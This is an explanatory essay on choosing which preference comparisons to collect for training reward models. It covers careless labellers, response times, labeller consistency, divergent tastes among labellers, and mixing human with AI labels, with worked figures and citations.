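Suppose a fifth of all answers are coin flips, whatever the question. A 60% preference then looks like a 58% one, so its margin over a tie shrinks from 10 points to 8. Distinguishing that preference from a tie takes 156 answers instead of 100. In general, if a share s of the answers is random, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

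Careless answers do more harm when the aim is to measure the size of a large gap. The next table shows the factor by which they increase the number of labels needed.

| Reward gap | 10% random answers | 20% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 9.0 |

With a gap of 4, careful labellers pick the worse response only 2% of the time, and the size of the gap can be estimated from how often they do so. If a fifth of the answers are random, the worse response is picked 11% of the time, mostly because of the random answers. The table also assumes that the developer knows the share of random answers. A reward model fitted without accounting for them will estimate a gap of 4 as about 2, however many labels it gets.

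### Are informative questions harder to answer?

Near-ties give the most information in theory, but people may answer them slowly or unreliably. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about educational conversations, each made by three annotators. The annotators split on 10% of the decisions, and those took nearly one standard deviation longer than the unanimous ones.

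Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology that predicts how much longer a hard choice takes. Evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time for a reward gap g, relative to a tie, is

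tanh(g/2) / (g/2).

| Reward gap | Decision time | Information from the choice | The same, per unit of time | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.12 |

Under this model, near-ties are worth the extra time people take to answer them. A tie takes about twice as long as a pair with a gap of 4 but gives 14 times as much information. Near-ties look even better when reading time is included, because people have to read both responses in either case.

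Unreliable answers are a bigger problem. If people answer pairs with a gap of 1 carefully but answer 8% of near-ties at random, near-ties lose their advantage per unit of time. They keep their advantage over pairs with a gap of 4 until 62% of the answers to near-ties are random. This is an argument for the moderate gaps that Shen and colleagues recommend.

The last column of the table shows how much a developer could learn by also recording how long each answer took. I have to assume here that all pairs have the same gap.

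The calculation applies Sawarni and colleagues' formula to such pairs. A quick answer suggests a strong preference, so recording the response time makes a label nearly seven times as informative when the gap is 4, but adds nothing when the options are tied. With response times included, each unit of decision time gives the same information whatever the gap.

The method requires separating out the time labellers spend reading, which is hard when the responses are long. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by only ranking each labeller's own answers from fastest to slowest. With simulated choices and times, its method matched the usual fit using 61–83% of the labels. For language models, it used agreement between annotators instead of time.

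An algorithm's uncertainty does not reliably predict what people find hard. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that the models' measures can differ from people's.

A better interface can make hard comparisons easier. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 160 crowdworkers compare chatbot responses, both as plain text and split into separate claims. Splitting the responses raised agreement with the choices stored in Anthropic's dataset from 61.6% to 66.3%, but added 18 seconds to each comparison. If the stored choices are correct, half as many labels give the same confidence, because agreement is further above chance. The split format then saves time overall when a plain-text comparison takes more than about 19 seconds.

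### Asking questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) tested active selection on people who answered the questions as the algorithm chose them. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A reliable answer to whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference.

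The study compared two selection rules. Volume removal is meant to pick the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate rewards, but its formula gives the highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. Information gain, the disagreement rule BALD, gives such a pair the lowest score.

Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a real robot. Each answered 15 questions chosen with each rule, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

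The participants didn't answer any randomly chosen questions, so the study can't show that active selection saved human effort. With simulated people, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. The study shows more clearly that a badly designed rule for active selection can produce questions people can't answer.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's expected information and stop when the penalty exceeds the expected information for every remaining question. The penalty can be the expected answering time, which measures effort more directly than a count of questions. The developer still has to decide how many seconds a bit of information is worth.

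### When people want different things

An 80% preference can mean that everyone picks the first response four times out of five, or that four people in five always pick it. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the Bradley–Terry model can describe differences between people if their individual biases are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, with the same spread. The model fails when people split into groups with opposite tastes. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) compares the result to serving two people lukewarm coffee that neither likes.

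*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone, however many are collected, can't reveal the mix of tastes among labellers, and that this takes rankings of at least three responses. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different quality matters most in each comparison, and no set of reward scores can reproduce such a cycle.

Active selection can make these errors worse by changing which pairs the reward model is fitted to. Suppose the model's only feature is the amount of detail in a response. On 90% of prompts, people choose the more detailed response 70% of the time, and on the other 10% they choose it 40% of the time. With random prompts, the more detailed response wins 67% of comparisons, so the model gives higher scores to more detailed responses. A rule that selects prompts on which people are divided might take 80% of its labels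 from the 10% group. The more detailed response then wins only 46% of comparisons, so the model gives higher scores to less detailed responses on every prompt, which is wrong for 90% of them.

A developer can correct the imbalance by giving more weight to labels from underrepresented prompts, but in this example 1,000 weighted labels are about as precise as 250 random ones. The correction would be unnecessary if the reward model could distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

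*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated moral choices and found that active selection performed worse, relative to asking random questions, the further people's decision rules were from the assumed model. Active selection carries a similar risk with AI labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over the pairs an algorithm selects.

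### Choosing who answers

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selects a labeller together with each pair. Every labeller has a consistency c for each subject, such as economics or music, and the chance of preferring the first response is the logistic function of c times the reward gap. The information in a label is then

c² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ,

and the algorithm uses D-optimal design to choose the pair and the labeller.

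On a near-tie, doubling a labeller's consistency quadruples the information, so the more consistent labeller is worth up to four times the price. On a lopsided pair, the algorithm could have predicted a very consistent labeller's answer. By the formula, information is highest when the labeller picks the better response about 92% of the time. For a gap of 4, a labeller with consistency c = 0.6 is therefore more useful than one with c = 1.

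The theory assumes the developer knows how consistent each labeller is. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate this from old labels, separately for each subject, so 20 labellers and ten subjects require 200 estimates. The experiments include the PRISM dataset, which makes such estimates possible because it records who gave each label. The method improved the reward estimates on PRISM and on other datasets.

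All labellers in this model share the same true rewards and differ only in how consistently they follow them. In a group that prefers long answers, someone who reliably prefers short ones would look inconsistent. The algorithm would then select that person less often, and the reward model would learn even less about the minority's preferences.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. The algorithm flips labels that the reward model strongly contradicts, and people label other doubtful pairs. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable.

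Adding human labels for 6% of Anthropic's data raised label accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained on the resulting labels had higher win rates than policies trained on human labels for every pair, such as 58.1% compared with 55.7% on Anthropic's data.

But the human labels in this experiment came from stored datasets, not from people answering new questions. Xu and colleagues first flipped 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels because a reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with those labels. The algorithm was therefore partly learning to predict another reward model, which is probably easier than predicting people. Creating the corrected labels also required the full set of human labels.

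The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to 87.7%, but that run also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%. The random baseline seems to have used neither step.

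Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model each mixture of labels would produce, and chose the mixture it rated best. A reward model trained on that mixture scored 7–13% higher on a benchmark than one trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. The method needs both kinds of label for its training pairs, so it can save human labels only on later pairs.

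In an influential earlier paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people rate about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems, concentrating on convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They estimated that choosing solutions this way made labels 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. But the labels for that comparison came from a large reward model trained on human labels, rather than directly from people.

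### Do cheap AI labels make human labels less important?

AI labels are most reliable where people agree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the responses. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 for agreement with people on that quarter, and did worse where people agreed less.

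*TaP* (2025) compared human and AI labels on 300 pairs. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and with AI labellers roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The AI labellers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they are reliable or that they share mistakes that extra AI labels wouldn't correct.

AI judges did much worse on personal preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge given a user's personal information predicted the user's strong preferences only 59.6% of the time. It also favoured answers that used this information far more often than the users did. A simple model fitted to fewer than 300 human choices reached 72.8% on people whose choices were not in its training data.

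Even with cheap AI labels, people therefore still seem to be needed for personal, contested and expert questions. They have fewer questions to answer, but each one can take many more answers. By the 1/ε² rule, it takes about six answers to tell a 90% preference from a tie, and 100 to tell a 60% preference from a tie.

Suppose a developer wants to settle 1,000 pairs separately. People choose the same response 90% of the time in 900 of them and 60% of the time in the other 100. Settling all the pairs takes about 15,600 human answers. If AI labels handle the 900 easy pairs, people still need to give 10,000 answers, so automating 90% of the pairs saves only 36% of the human work. A reward model that shares information between pairs would need fewer answers in both cases. If the 100 close pairs reflect two groups with different tastes, extra answers would only measure the size of each group more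 precisely.
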